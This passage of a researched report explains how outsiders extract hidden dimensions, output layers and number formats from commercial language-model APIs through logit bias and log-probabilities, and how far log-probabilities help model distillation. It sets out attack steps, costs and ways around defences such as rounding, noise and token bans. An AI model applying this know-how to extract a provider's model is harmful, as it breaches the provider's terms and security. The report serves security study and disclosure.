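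There isn't much room to improve on this. A response that can be any of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits, and specifying a logit between −100 and 0 to the same precision takes nearly 25 bits. If logits are spread evenly over that range, any method needs at least about three queries per token.

In exact arithmetic, these methods recover only the differences between logits, because adding the same vector to every row of W would shift all the logits for a prompt equally and leave every probability unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding can reveal this shared component. Software usually adds biases in a number format whose steps double in size at each power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875, which give the same probabilities. The customer adds 2 to the first token and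 very slightly more than 4 to the second. With the higher pair, both sums round to 32 and the tokens tie. With the lower pair, the sums are just below 32, where the steps are fine enough to preserve the slight excess, so the second token wins. The winning token can therefore reveal which pair the model produced.

Chen and Gong used this to extract the complete output layer of a tiny story-writing model, 512 tokens by 64 dimensions, up to the unknown G, from its token choices alone. Their method needs the service to compute exactly the same logits each time, and Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API did not. A provider can prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference they had observed without changing which tokens the model chose.

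### Which restrictions help

The table shows how many queries it takes to get one full logit vector through each interface, again with a vocabulary of 100,000 and without the shortcut of a known image.

| What the customer can use | Queries per full logit vector |
|---|---|
| Bias, with 20 visible log-probabilities that reflect it | About 5,300 |
| Bias, with 5 visible log-probabilities that reflect it | 25,000 |
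| Bias, with 1 visible log-probability that reflects it | 100,000 |
| Bias, with no log-probabilities that reflect it | About 370,000 |
| Log-probabilities without bias | No known practical method |

Showing fewer tokens does little on its own. Carlini and colleagues devised an attack for an API that shows only the top log-probability and allows only a bias of −1. Lowering the logit of "7" by 1 in the toy model raises the log-probability of "21" from −0.185 to −0.111. The size of that rise gives the probability of "7":

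$$p = \frac{1 - e^{\,y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}}}{1 - 1/e} = \frac{1 - e^{-0.074}}{0.632} \approx 11.2\%$$

Here y' is the log-probability after the bias. The method needs one query per token, four times as many as with five visible tokens. Its main drawback is low precision, because suppressing a very rare token barely changes the top log-probability. The tests recovered only about six bits.

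Since March 2024, OpenAI has kept the bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities. This doesn't prevent the attack, but it raises the number of queries needed about fifteenfold, from 25,000 to 370,000. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still treats OpenAI's API as open to the halving method. In the toy model, the customer would take the reported −0.185 for "21", subtract the bias of 4 that "147" needed, and get −4.185 for "147". The restriction also has to cover the token that the model writes. If the API reported the original log-probability of a token that a bias had forced into the answer, a customer could force each token in turn and read its value, using 100,000 queries per vector.

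Removing logit bias is the strongest change a provider can make to the API. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that the rank argument still applies. They assumed an API that returns only the log-probability of the sampled token. They prompted 32 open models with strings of unusual characters, which almost any token might follow, and sampled up to a million times per prompt. They then kept the tokens that had appeared under many of the same prompts and analysed the singular values of the resulting smaller matrix of log-probabilities.

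Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, though exactly right for four models. To get within 30%, they typically needed hundreds of billions of tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the logit-bias attack. By also timing the responses, they estimated the number of layers and the total number of parameters. Given the correct hidden dimension, these estimates were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. So without logit bias, an outsider gets rough estimates of a model's size and shape but no copy of the output layer.

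Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits. That seems too strong, since OpenAI's reference page still lists the logit-bias setting and *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) cites several hosted APIs that document it. Removing the setting would inconvenience honest customers.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. They say this would block their attack, but it would do so only if the list is short or does not affect the reported log-probabilities. Otherwise a customer could forbid four of the five visible tokens, keep the fifth as a reference, read the next four, and work down through the vocabulary. With a limit of 300 forbidden tokens, the customer would see only about 300 logits per prompt, far fewer than the hidden dimension of a large model.

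A provider could similarly limit the number of biased queries for each prompt, so that nobody sees as many logits as the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues point out that a limit based on the true dimension would reveal that dimension, and that the provider would have to pool records of all customers' queries to catch someone using many accounts.

Rounding or noise weakens the attack by raising the singular values that should be zero. In a matrix with V rows and n columns, random errors with standard deviation σ produce singular values of up to about

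$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{n}\right)$$

Rounding log-probabilities to two decimal places gives errors of about 0.003, so with 100,000 tokens and 5,000 prompts the surplus singular values rise to about 1.1. Any real direction with a smaller singular value can't be distinguished from them. An outsider can counter this by using more prompts, since four times as many would double the real singular values but raise the surplus ones by less than a fifth. If the reported values reflect the bias, the outsider can also recover the missing digits by changing the bias in tiny steps and seeing where the rounded value changes.

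Adding fresh noise to each response is an even weaker defense, because customers can average it out by repeating a query. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested noise that stays the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt. This noise also makes the log-probabilities less accurate for honest customers. OpenAI's API already had some accidental variation, because it seemed to answer from several slightly different copies of the model. Finlayson and colleagues used a second reference token to tell the copies apart. They estimated that with four copies, getting each vector would take about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

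Storing the model's weights less precisely does not keep an attacker from finding its hidden dimension. When Carlini and colleagues reduced LLaMA-7B to 8 and then 4 bits, they found the same dimension with the same number of queries, because the output layer's entries became less precise but its number of columns did not change.

### A limit built into the architecture

These API restrictions change how much it costs to find the small space, but they don't remove it. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the space comes from the architecture, because any model that turns a short internal vector into a longer list of logits through a single matrix has one.

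A provider could disguise the dimension after training. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise too weak to disturb the predictions, which made the model appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. This misleads an outsider about the model's size, but the genuine directions remain in the data.

Eliminating the small space requires a different model. One option is to split the output layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the parts and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. For 100,000 tokens, the last matrix would need more than 10 billion parameters, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary output layer with a hidden dimension of 4,096. Another option is to build a model that reads and writes single bytes. Its vocabulary of a few hundred symbols is smaller than the hidden dimension, so the logits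 can fill the whole space. Finlayson and colleagues consider changing the model the most expensive defence, because the provider would have to train a new one.

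## Parameter recovery measured on commercial interfaces

In early 2024, two research teams applied this algebra to models OpenAI was then selling. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission and helped them check their answers. Finlayson and colleagues reported no such check, so their best-known number remains an estimate.

### The measurements of early 2024

Carlini and colleagues used logit bias and the five visible log-probabilities to attack five models that were on sale on 1 January 2024. These were the only commercial models they could get permission to attack in advance.

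| Model | Hidden dimension | Finding the dimension | Recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million queries, $1 | Under 20 million queries, $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million queries, $2 | Under 40 million queries, $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million queries, $2 | Not attempted; estimate $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million queries, $200 | Not attempted; estimate under 400 million queries, $2,000 |
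| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 1106) | Withheld | Under 40 million queries, $800 | Not attempted; estimate under 400 million queries, $8,000 |

Carlini and colleagues write in one passage that both attacks worked on all five models, but their results table lists the full recovery as not carried out on the last three, to protect OpenAI's weights. The two complete recoveries cost about $16 together. The often-quoted $2,000 for GPT-3.5 is the estimate for the Instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much, probably because the API added seven tokens to every chat query.

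OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right. To check the two recovered output layers, the team found the transformation that best aligned each matrix with the real one, then measured the remaining error, which was about 0.0005 per weight for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. On open models, the error for a randomly initialised matrix was about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times as large. The alignment required the real weights, so outsiders could not have done this check without OpenAI's cooperation. The team deleted its data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, kept the GPT-3.5 dimensions secret.

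Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of 4,096 for the embedding size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of next-token probabilities from a newer release, version 0125. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They chose the lower figure of 4,096 because designers traditionally use powers of two and because corrupted outputs can only add directions to the data, which would make the measured size too high.

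The inference that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a hidden dimension of 4,096 is fairly weak. It requires at least 504 corrupted outputs, more than 8% of the sample, whereas the same method found the exact dimension of several small open models. Designers also don't always use powers of two. Carlini and colleagues found 1,536 for OpenAI's own Babbage-002, and two of the LLaMA models have hidden dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656. A dimension of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the measurement with few or no corrupted outputs. Finlayson and colleagues' guess that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token depends on the 4,096 figure, because they based it on the size of most known models with that hidden dimension.

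They put the cost at under $1,000. By their own price estimates, recovering the model's whole image (the small space that contains all its outputs) would cost $512 if the API always gave the same answer to the same query. It would cost $2,724 if the API answered from four slightly different copies of the model, the kind of variation they had seen at OpenAI. Finding only the hidden dimension would cost about $240 at the same prices, even with four copies, because it requires reading 6,000 tokens per prompt instead of 100,000. Carlini and colleagues' estimate for the chat model is higher, at $8,000, because it allows for four times as many queries as the $512 estimate, at four times the price per query.

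### Disclosure and repair

Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack to every vulnerable service they knew of, and to several others where a variant might have worked. They followed the standard 90-day disclosure period. Google acted first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. They described Google's change only as a mitigation, and their results table covers only OpenAI's models, so there is no public figure for how much of PaLM-2 an outsider could have recovered or what it would have cost.

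Carlini and colleagues had suggested banning requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. OpenAI made a milder change, which kept the bias from altering the reported log-probabilities. It had already banned a similar combination in 2023, when it stopped customers from using log-probabilities with "echo", an option that repeated the prompt in the response. That combination had let customers read log-probabilities for text they supplied. With it, the attack would have needed fewer queries, because a single query could have returned values at every position of a long prompt.

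OpenAI's repair raised the number of queries needed for each full logit vector about fifteenfold. If the price rose in proportion, the cost of recovering Ada's output layer would have gone from $4 to about $60, and the estimated cost for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from $2,000 to about $30,000. Recovery was still possible, and a large company could easily pay either amount.

### Number formats from 20 log-probabilities

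Even without a logit bias, log-probabilities revealed some details of how companies run their models. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from a single response. Their method needs a list of 20 log-probabilities, the length OpenAI introduced in March 2024.

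The number format BF16 uses 16 bits per number, compared with 32 for FP32, and can represent only 65,536 values, with gaps of about 0.008 just above 1. Logits in BF16 therefore lie on a coarse grid. The softmax step subtracts the same constant from every logit, which shifts the log-probabilities off the grid, but a customer can search for the constant that shifts them back.

The four tokens of the toy vocabulary had log-probabilities of −0.185, −2.185, −3.185 and −4.185. Adding 4.185 or 3.185 turns them all into whole numbers, but adding 4.3 does not, so a customer could conclude that the logits came in steps of one. With BF16, the first log-probability must come from one of 65,536 possible logits, so there are at most 65,536 constants to try. Each further log-probability eliminates most of the remaining constants, and the whole search takes milliseconds. If no constant fits any of the coarser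 formats, the method reports FP32.

*Precision extraction* describes a test of its method for identifying number formats, using an open model whose logits the team had rounded to known formats. The method confused two similar 8-bit formats in 11% of cases. The team also tested commercial models, using 100 prompts for each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models appeared to use FP32, while the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families appeared to use BF16. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts indicated the same format, though nobody outside the companies can confirm the results.

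The BF16 findings are more convincing than the FP32 ones. Twenty numbers would almost never fit a coarse grid by accident, but the method defaults to FP32 when no other format fits. If a provider rescaled its logits in 32-bit arithmetic before the softmax, the method would report FP32 whatever the original format. Zhang and colleagues call the leak relatively minor, and adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities would stop it. A competitor might learn something about OpenAI's hardware and running costs from the number format, but it doesn't help anyone train a student model.

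They also write that the current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer expose log-probabilities. This is slightly too strong for OpenAI, which still allows them on some models with reasoning switched off, but it seems right for Google. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told that the API intentionally no longer returns them for any 3.X model.

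### Estimating a model's size without logit bias

In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, their attack that works without logit bias. The attacker needs the log-probability of each sampled token and the ability to raise the temperature to 2, the maximum on most APIs, so that unlikely tokens appear more often. Estimating the number of layers also requires response times and a set of known models for calibration.

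The estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, but the error varied widely across the 32 models. The estimate was within 10% for 12 models and off by 49% to 64% for the hardest ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, were easier, with an average error of 9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate fell well short of the true dimension of 4,096 because even the largest budget did not reveal all the directions.

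That largest budget was a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts, or 20 billion requests. At a thousand requests a second, an attacker would need about 230 days. A more typical attack in these tests used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The attack would give only a rough estimate of a number that Carlini and colleagues recovered for Ada for $1. Ellis and colleagues think that better prompts or a better algorithm might reduce the cost.

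The timing part is much cheaper, at about 10 million tokens. When a prompt is long and the answer very short, the response time T depends mainly on how long the model takes to read the prompt. For a model with L layers, hidden dimension d and a prompt of ℓ tokens, Ellis and colleagues use

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

They fit α and β on known models, time the target on prompts of various lengths, and solve for L. A formula for a typical LLaMA-style model then converts L and d into a total parameter count.

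The average error of about 50% in layers and parameters applies when the attacker already knows the hidden dimension. The team also tested using its own estimates of the hidden dimension, with a budget of 800 billion tokens and a somewhat different set of models. The average errors were then about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for layers and 65% for parameters. With a 65% error, the estimate for a 100-billion-parameter model might be 35 billion or 165 billion. Qwen 3.5 models needed a different value of β, so an attacker who guesses the target's design wrongly will get less accurate estimates.

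Ellis and colleagues ran all the models themselves, and none had more than 30 billion parameters, so the results only show what a commercial API with this level of access might leak. A commercial service may run on unfamiliar hardware shared among many customers, which would make the timings harder to interpret. The hidden-dimension step also requires log-probabilities, which the API does not return for the Gemini 3 models.

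A model's size can be estimated even if its interface hides every number. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li (2026) that needs only the model's text output. Li tests the model on obscure factual questions and compares its score with those of open models of known size, on the theory that a model needs more parameters to memorise more facts.

### What an output layer is worth

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the output layer holds about 2% of all parameters. The share shrinks as models grow. Each layer of a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, has about 12d² parameters, while the output layer has Vd for a vocabulary of V tokens. In a large model with L layers, the output layer's share is therefore roughly

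$$\frac{Vd}{12Ld^2} = \frac{V}{12Ld}$$

The largest LLaMA has 65 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192. Its output layer has 262 million parameters (a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens × 8,192 dimensions), or 0.4% of the total.

Even a large share of the parameters would not give whoever held it the model's abilities, which depend on the earlier layers. The toy model's output layer gives "21" the highest score when it receives the internal vector (2, 1), but given (3, 0) it gives "21", "7" and "147" equal scores.

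Distillers also have little reason to extract the teacher's output layer, because they usually start from an open model that already has a working one. To use the teacher's layer, they would need a student with the same vocabulary and hidden dimension, and would then have to retrain the student's other layers to produce vectors that suit it. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. Finlayson and colleagues likewise doubt that knowing the hidden dimension would help a competitor improve its own model.

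The layer has other uses. Its width gives a rough idea of the model's size. An outsider who recovers the layer again after an update can tell whether the provider changed it. Finlayson and colleagues point out that its geometry can reveal tokens that can never be the model's most likely output, and that prompting with these tokens may cause odd behaviour. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the small space of possible outputs to help recover hidden prompts, such as a company's private instructions to its chatbot. These uses give providers reason to protect the layer, but none of them makes a student model more capable.

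### A claimed clone

In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker can use a stolen output layer to build a close copy of a model. They recovered a teacher's output layer, froze it inside a student, and trained the student's remaining layers to match the teacher's probabilities. They report that a student of the same size reproduced 97.6% of the teacher's "hidden-state geometry" after fewer than 10,000 queries and less than 24 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

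The teacher was distilGPT-2, a public model with 81 million parameters. Its small size makes the stolen part look far more valuable than it would be in a commercial model. Each layer adds 7.1 million parameters to a student, so the student that matched the teacher's size had 42.6 million of its 81.2 million parameters in its six layers. The other 38.6 million, or 48%, came from the teacher. With the largest LLaMA, an attacker would start with 0.4% of the parameters.

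The query count depends on access that commercial APIs don't offer. Gharami and colleagues assume that each query returns more unrounded logits than the hidden dimension, or at least 769 for this teacher. They cite Carlini and colleagues as evidence that outsiders can get logits from commercial services. But an API like OpenAI's since March 2024 requires 3.7 queries per logit, so 769 logits would take about 2,800 queries per prompt, and 10,000 queries would cover three prompts.

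The 97.6% figure is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A student with only four layers scored 97.3%, so the measure barely separates better copies from worse ones. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) found an average of 97.7% between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, which Hugging Face made from GPT-2 by ordinary distillation. The two studies may have matched layers differently, and Hugging Face had full access to GPT-2, but the 97.6% figure is still not evidence that the theft produced an unusual result.

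The language scores, measured as perplexity, are less credible. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The teacher scored 1,826 on Wikipedia text and the student 1,959, which Gharami and colleagues present as an increase of only 7.3%. Working language models normally score in the tens on such text, so something was probably wrong with the test. Gharami and colleagues got similar scores on a second collection of Wikipedia text and concluded that the student had captured the teacher's "latent reasoning", although neither test contained any reasoning problems.

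Every student in the paper received the teacher's stolen output layer, so the results don't show whether it helped. A fair test would train two otherwise identical students on the same teacher outputs, one with the stolen layer and one with its own, and count how many queries each needed to reach a given score.

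## Experiments on the training value of log-probabilities

A teacher's output layer is of little use to a distiller, but the teacher's log-probabilities might be useful because a student can train on them directly. A distiller without log-probabilities can still train on the sampled text, so withholding them deprives the distiller only of what a student learns from probabilities and cannot learn as efficiently from text.

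### The cost of estimating probabilities from samples

A distiller can estimate a hidden probability by sampling the same context repeatedly, as with "147" in the toy example. If the true probability is p, and the distiller will accept a standard error of r as a fraction of p, the number of samples is

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2} = \frac{0.99}{0.01 \times 0.1^2} = 9{,}900$$

for a probability of 1% and an error of 10%. A token with a probability of 50% takes only 100 samples, so the expense lies in the unlikely tokens. A list of log-probabilities also covers many tokens at once. Hinton and colleagues gave this as a reason for training on probabilities, since each example carries more information and the training steps vary less from one example to the next.

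Like the earlier figure for "147", 9,900 greatly overstates what a student loses, because the noise averages out across contexts. If the teacher gives "however" a 1% chance of coming next in each of 9,900 different contexts, sampling once from each produces "however" about 99 times. A student that treats the contexts as alike then learns a probability close to 1%. The distiller gets this without repeating a query, and the same samples also teach the student about many other words. Text is a poorer substitute for log-probabilities when a context resembles nothing else in the training data, because the student then has only one sample to learn from.

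*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on text and matching probabilities have the same target, both for single tokens and for whole responses. Sampling adds noise, and experiments are needed to show how much it matters.

### Speech recognition in 2015

Hinton and colleagues ran an early test on speech, using a network with 85 million parameters that sorted short slices of sound into 14,000 categories. After training on about 700 million labelled examples, the network classified 58.9% of test slices correctly. With only 3% of the examples, about 20 million, accuracy fell to 44.5%. They then trained on the same 3% using the probabilities from a model trained on the full set, and accuracy rose to 57.0%. This recovered 87% of the accuracy lost by cutting the data.

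The large gain from probabilities in this result doesn't show what an API customer would lose without them, because the plain labels came from the recordings' transcripts. A distiller without probabilities would still get the teacher's text, which contains some of what the teacher learned from its larger training set.

### How many probabilities a student needs

In top-k truncation, a student sees only the probabilities of the teacher's k most likely tokens. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on students with 300 million parameters in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. The students trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, and a teacher ten times their size supplied probabilities for the next token at each position. The table gives each student's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and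 a loss lower by 0.06 means that the student gave the correct token about 6% more probability on average.

| What the student learned from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Web text alone | 2.81 |
| Teacher's top 5 probabilities | 2.96 |
| Teacher's top 12 | 2.87 |
| Teacher's top 25 | 2.82 |
| Teacher's top 100 | 2.77 |
| Teacher's top 300 | 2.76 |
| 50 random draws from the teacher (about 12 different tokens) | 2.75 |
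| All the teacher's probabilities | 2.75 |

Training on short lists of log-probabilities gave worse results than training without a teacher. This was true in the rows for both 12 and 25 tokens, and OpenAI's limit of 20 falls between them. The problem is that the student has no target for the missing probability. In the toy vocabulary, if the API returns only "21" at 83.1% and "7" at 11.2%, the remaining 5.7% is missing. Training then pushes "3" and "147" towards zero and scales the other two up to 88.1% and 11.9%. The student becomes overconfident and doesn't learn about the unlikely tokens.

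The random draws avoided this bias. With 50 draws, the standard error on a probability of 1% is 141% of its value, so the estimate for any single context is nearly worthless. The student still did as well as one that saw every probability. Anshumann and colleagues also compared the direction of the training steps. Steps based on random draws differed by 4° from those based on the full list, while steps based on the top 50 tokens differed by 48°. This is good evidence that training needs far less precision than the calculated 9,900 samples would provide. Repeated sampling is still unattractive, because it would take 50 queries for every position in a text, and a distiller could use those queries on new prompts instead.

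A distiller can also correct most of the damage caused by a short list. Anshumann and colleagues assigned the missing probability to the token that actually came next. With this correction, the top 5 tokens gave 44% of the benefit of the full list, the top 20 gave 73% and the top 100 gave 97%. By this measure, OpenAI made its log-probabilities considerably more useful for training when it lengthened the list from 5 tokens to 20 in March 2024.

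Other experiments support the correction. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) found that keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the loss by 0.11. Giving the real next token a 30% weight in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 of its level with the full list. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) found almost no difference in training loss between using the top 100 tokens and the full list, even without a correction. However, its student was a compressed version of the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, so it probably agreed with the teacher about most unlikely tokens from the start.

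Loss may also exaggerate the harm of using only the top probabilities. In a larger run, Anshumann and colleagues trained students with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training on only the top 12 probabilities again gave a worse loss than training on web text alone, 2.50 against 2.37. Yet the student trained on 12 probabilities scored slightly higher on standard language tests, 56.6 against 55.6, and a student trained on the full list scored 57.5. When another model judged the students' written answers, the student trained on 12 probabilities scored lower than the one trained on web text, 58.0 against 60.2. A list of 20 log-probabilities therefore has some training value, but a distiller who uses it carelessly may get nothing from it.

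### When ordinary text catches up

The advantage of training on a teacher's probabilities shrinks as the student gets more data. Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted formulas that predict a student's loss. They compared students that learned from a teacher's probabilities with students that learned from web text alone. The probabilities helped when data was limited, but with enough data the students trained on web text always caught up. A stronger teacher helped only up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate it well and the student's loss rose.

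Their formulas predict that a student with 546 million parameters, trained on 11 billion tokens, would reach a loss of about 2.42 with a teacher of 1.8 billion parameters and 2.51 without one. Without the teacher, the student would need about 26 billion tokens to reach 2.42, or 2.4 times as many. The formulas are accurate to about 1%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 34 billion tokens. Anshumann and colleagues also found that the teacher's advantage shrinks with more training data. When they trained their small students on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, the loss was 2.48 with or without the teacher, although the students trained with the teacher still did slightly better on language tests.

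These studies use training on web pages as the baseline, but an API customer without log-probabilities would train on the teacher's text. *Logits-Based Finetuning* (2025) has a more relevant baseline. It reports an average improvement of 7.28% on nine mathematics tests over earlier models fine-tuned on text. But models from different projects can differ in much more than this, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the probabilities.

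### Teachers that score the student's own text

The largest reported savings come from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores. A student that only reads a teacher's work never learns how to continue after a mistake of its own. On-policy distillation addresses this by giving the student a reward for each token x in its own attempt:

$$\text{reward} = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(x) - \log p_{\text{student}}(x)$$

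Suppose the student gives each of the four toy tokens a probability of 25%, which is a log-probability of −1.386. It then receives a reward of +1.20 for writing "21", −0.80 for "7" and −2.80 for "147". These rewards distinguish a plausible mistake from a bad one, which training on the sampled answer "21" did not do. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a dense reward because every token receives one. Ordinary reinforcement learning might give a single reward for the whole attempt.

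The best-known measurements are in *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, on another model's responses to 400,000 prompts. It then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They extrapolated that further fine-tuning would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 additional prompts. The student made four attempts at each, so the teacher scored about 308,000 texts. This stage took between 9 and 30 times less computing than the extra fine-tuning would have. The larger figure includes the computing needed to generate the teacher's responses for fine-tuning.

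The Qwen3 team had earlier compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Distillation brought their student to 74.4% on the same competition after 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920. Thinking Machines Lab also trained a student on 5,120 scored attempts at a single mathematics problem, and it came close to its teacher's result on the competition. A teacher's scores evidently contain much more information than a single correct answer.

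It is hard to say how much of the saving comes from the log-probabilities, because the figure of 2 million prompts is an extrapolation and the comparison changes two things at once. The student gets log-probabilities instead of text, and it trains on its own outputs instead of another model's. A distiller can train a student on its own outputs without log-probabilities.

### Two kinds of log-probability

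An API can return log-probabilities for the tokens that the teacher generates, for text that the customer supplies, or for both. Which of these it returns determines which methods a distiller can use.

| Method | What the teacher's API must return |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Text |
| Matching probabilities on the teacher's own responses | Log-probabilities of generated tokens, with alternatives |
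| Matching probabilities on web pages or other existing text | Log-probabilities of supplied text, with alternatives |
| On-policy distillation | Log-probabilities of supplied text |
| Practice that the teacher grades in words | Text |

If a provider stops returning log-probabilities for generated tokens, distillers can no longer train a student to match the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own responses. If it refuses to score text that users supply, on-policy distillation in its usual form stops working, and so does the method that Busbridge et al. and Anshumann et al. used on web text. OpenAI removed the most direct way to get such scores when it restricted the echo option in 2023, and its later lists of 20 tokens did not restore it.

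Those lists suit some training objectives better than others. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that one common objective compares the two models on the teacher's most likely tokens, while its reverse uses the student's. A list of the teacher's top 20 tokens works for the first objective but may omit tokens the student rates as likely, which the second needs. A customer could try to imitate scoring by sending the student's text one prefix at a time and reading the list for the next token, but this would take 500 queries for a 500-token text and would work only if the API continued partial answers. Recovering the missing values through logit bias would take even more queries.

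Log-probabilities are also harder to train on when the teacher and student have different vocabularies. If the teacher's vocabulary contains "147" and the student writes it as "14" and "7", the teacher's probability for "147" has no direct counterpart in the student's list. Researchers can align the two vocabularies, but this complicates the training. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, the strongest closed teachers for web-browsing agents usually offer neither full probabilities nor a matching vocabulary. Many distillers would therefore have struggled to use the log-probabilities that a provider withholds.

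### Substitutes that need only text

Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's responses is still the standard way to distil closed models, according to *SODA* (2026). Newer methods also train the student on its own responses. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* does this by training a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. The student is rewarded for responses the discriminator rates highly, and the discriminator keeps training as the student improves.

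The experiment used 200,000 responses from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o graded the students. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 with the discriminator, while the teacher scored 51.7. A student this small is unlikely to be better than GPT-5-Chat in general, so the test probably measured the style of short chat answers more than ability. The fine-tuned student shared more exact word sequences with the teacher than the student trained with the discriminator did, despite its lower score.

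Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most useful direct comparison in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They kept the teacher, student and mathematics prompts the same and varied what the student received. The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B and the student was Qwen3-4B, both answering without long reasoning. Scores are averages over four competition tests.

| Training | What the teacher supplied | Score |
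|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Text | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation | Log-probabilities of the student's text | 32.8 |
| An improved version of on-policy distillation | Log-probabilities of the student's text | 35.3 |
| Practice with written criteria | Text | 45.9 |

The teacher scored 56.5. In the second and third rows, log-probabilities raised the score by 17.2 points and text raised it by 1.7. The last method did better still without log-probabilities, so those two rows alone would exaggerate the value of log-probabilities relative to text. For each problem, the teacher writes four solutions, compares them with eight attempts by the student, and draws up four to 12 criteria, such as whether each step follows from the last. The teacher then checks every attempt against the criteria, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts that meet more of them.

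This method needed 1,600 prompts to match the best AIME 2024 score of standard on-policy distillation, which took 15,400. Each prompt takes about 13 requests to the teacher: four solutions, one set of criteria and eight checks. That makes about 21,000 requests in total, well below the 123,000 attempts that the teacher had to score in standard distillation. Hong and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt. The teacher's log-probabilities ranked the correct attempt higher only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the written criteria did so 90% of the time.

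They also used GPT-5.2 as the teacher, through its ordinary text interface. The student's average rose from 15.6 to 49.3, compared with the teacher's 62.3. Most of this gain did not depend on the elaborate criteria, since a single overall grade from GPT-5.2 for each attempt produced 46.7. The discriminator method reached only 19.5, so its success with chat did not carry over to mathematics. The gains were much smaller when the student could reason at length before answering, with its AIME 2024 score rising from 70.4 to 75.4.

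The student probably benefited mainly from practice with a competent grader and learned little that was specific to the teacher. On problems with known answers, a program could do much of the grading. This weakens the case for withholding log-probabilities, because a distiller can replace them with something even easier to obtain. OpenAI's usage policy forbids using its models as graders in this way, but the API's technical limits do not prevent it.

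A distiller can also use an open model as the scorer in place of the closed one. The distiller would fine-tune the open model on the closed teacher's text, then use it to score the student's attempts, with full access to its log-probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab notes that any open model trained to follow instructions can score text this way. Its own experiment was similar, because the 400,000 responses came from one model, QwQ-32B, and the scores from another, Qwen3-8B. However, the student would learn to imitate the open model, including whatever that model had failed to learn from the closed teacher. Thinking Machines Lab did not measure how much of a closed model's ability remains after both steps.

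## Experiments on full reasoning, summaries and rebuilt reasoning

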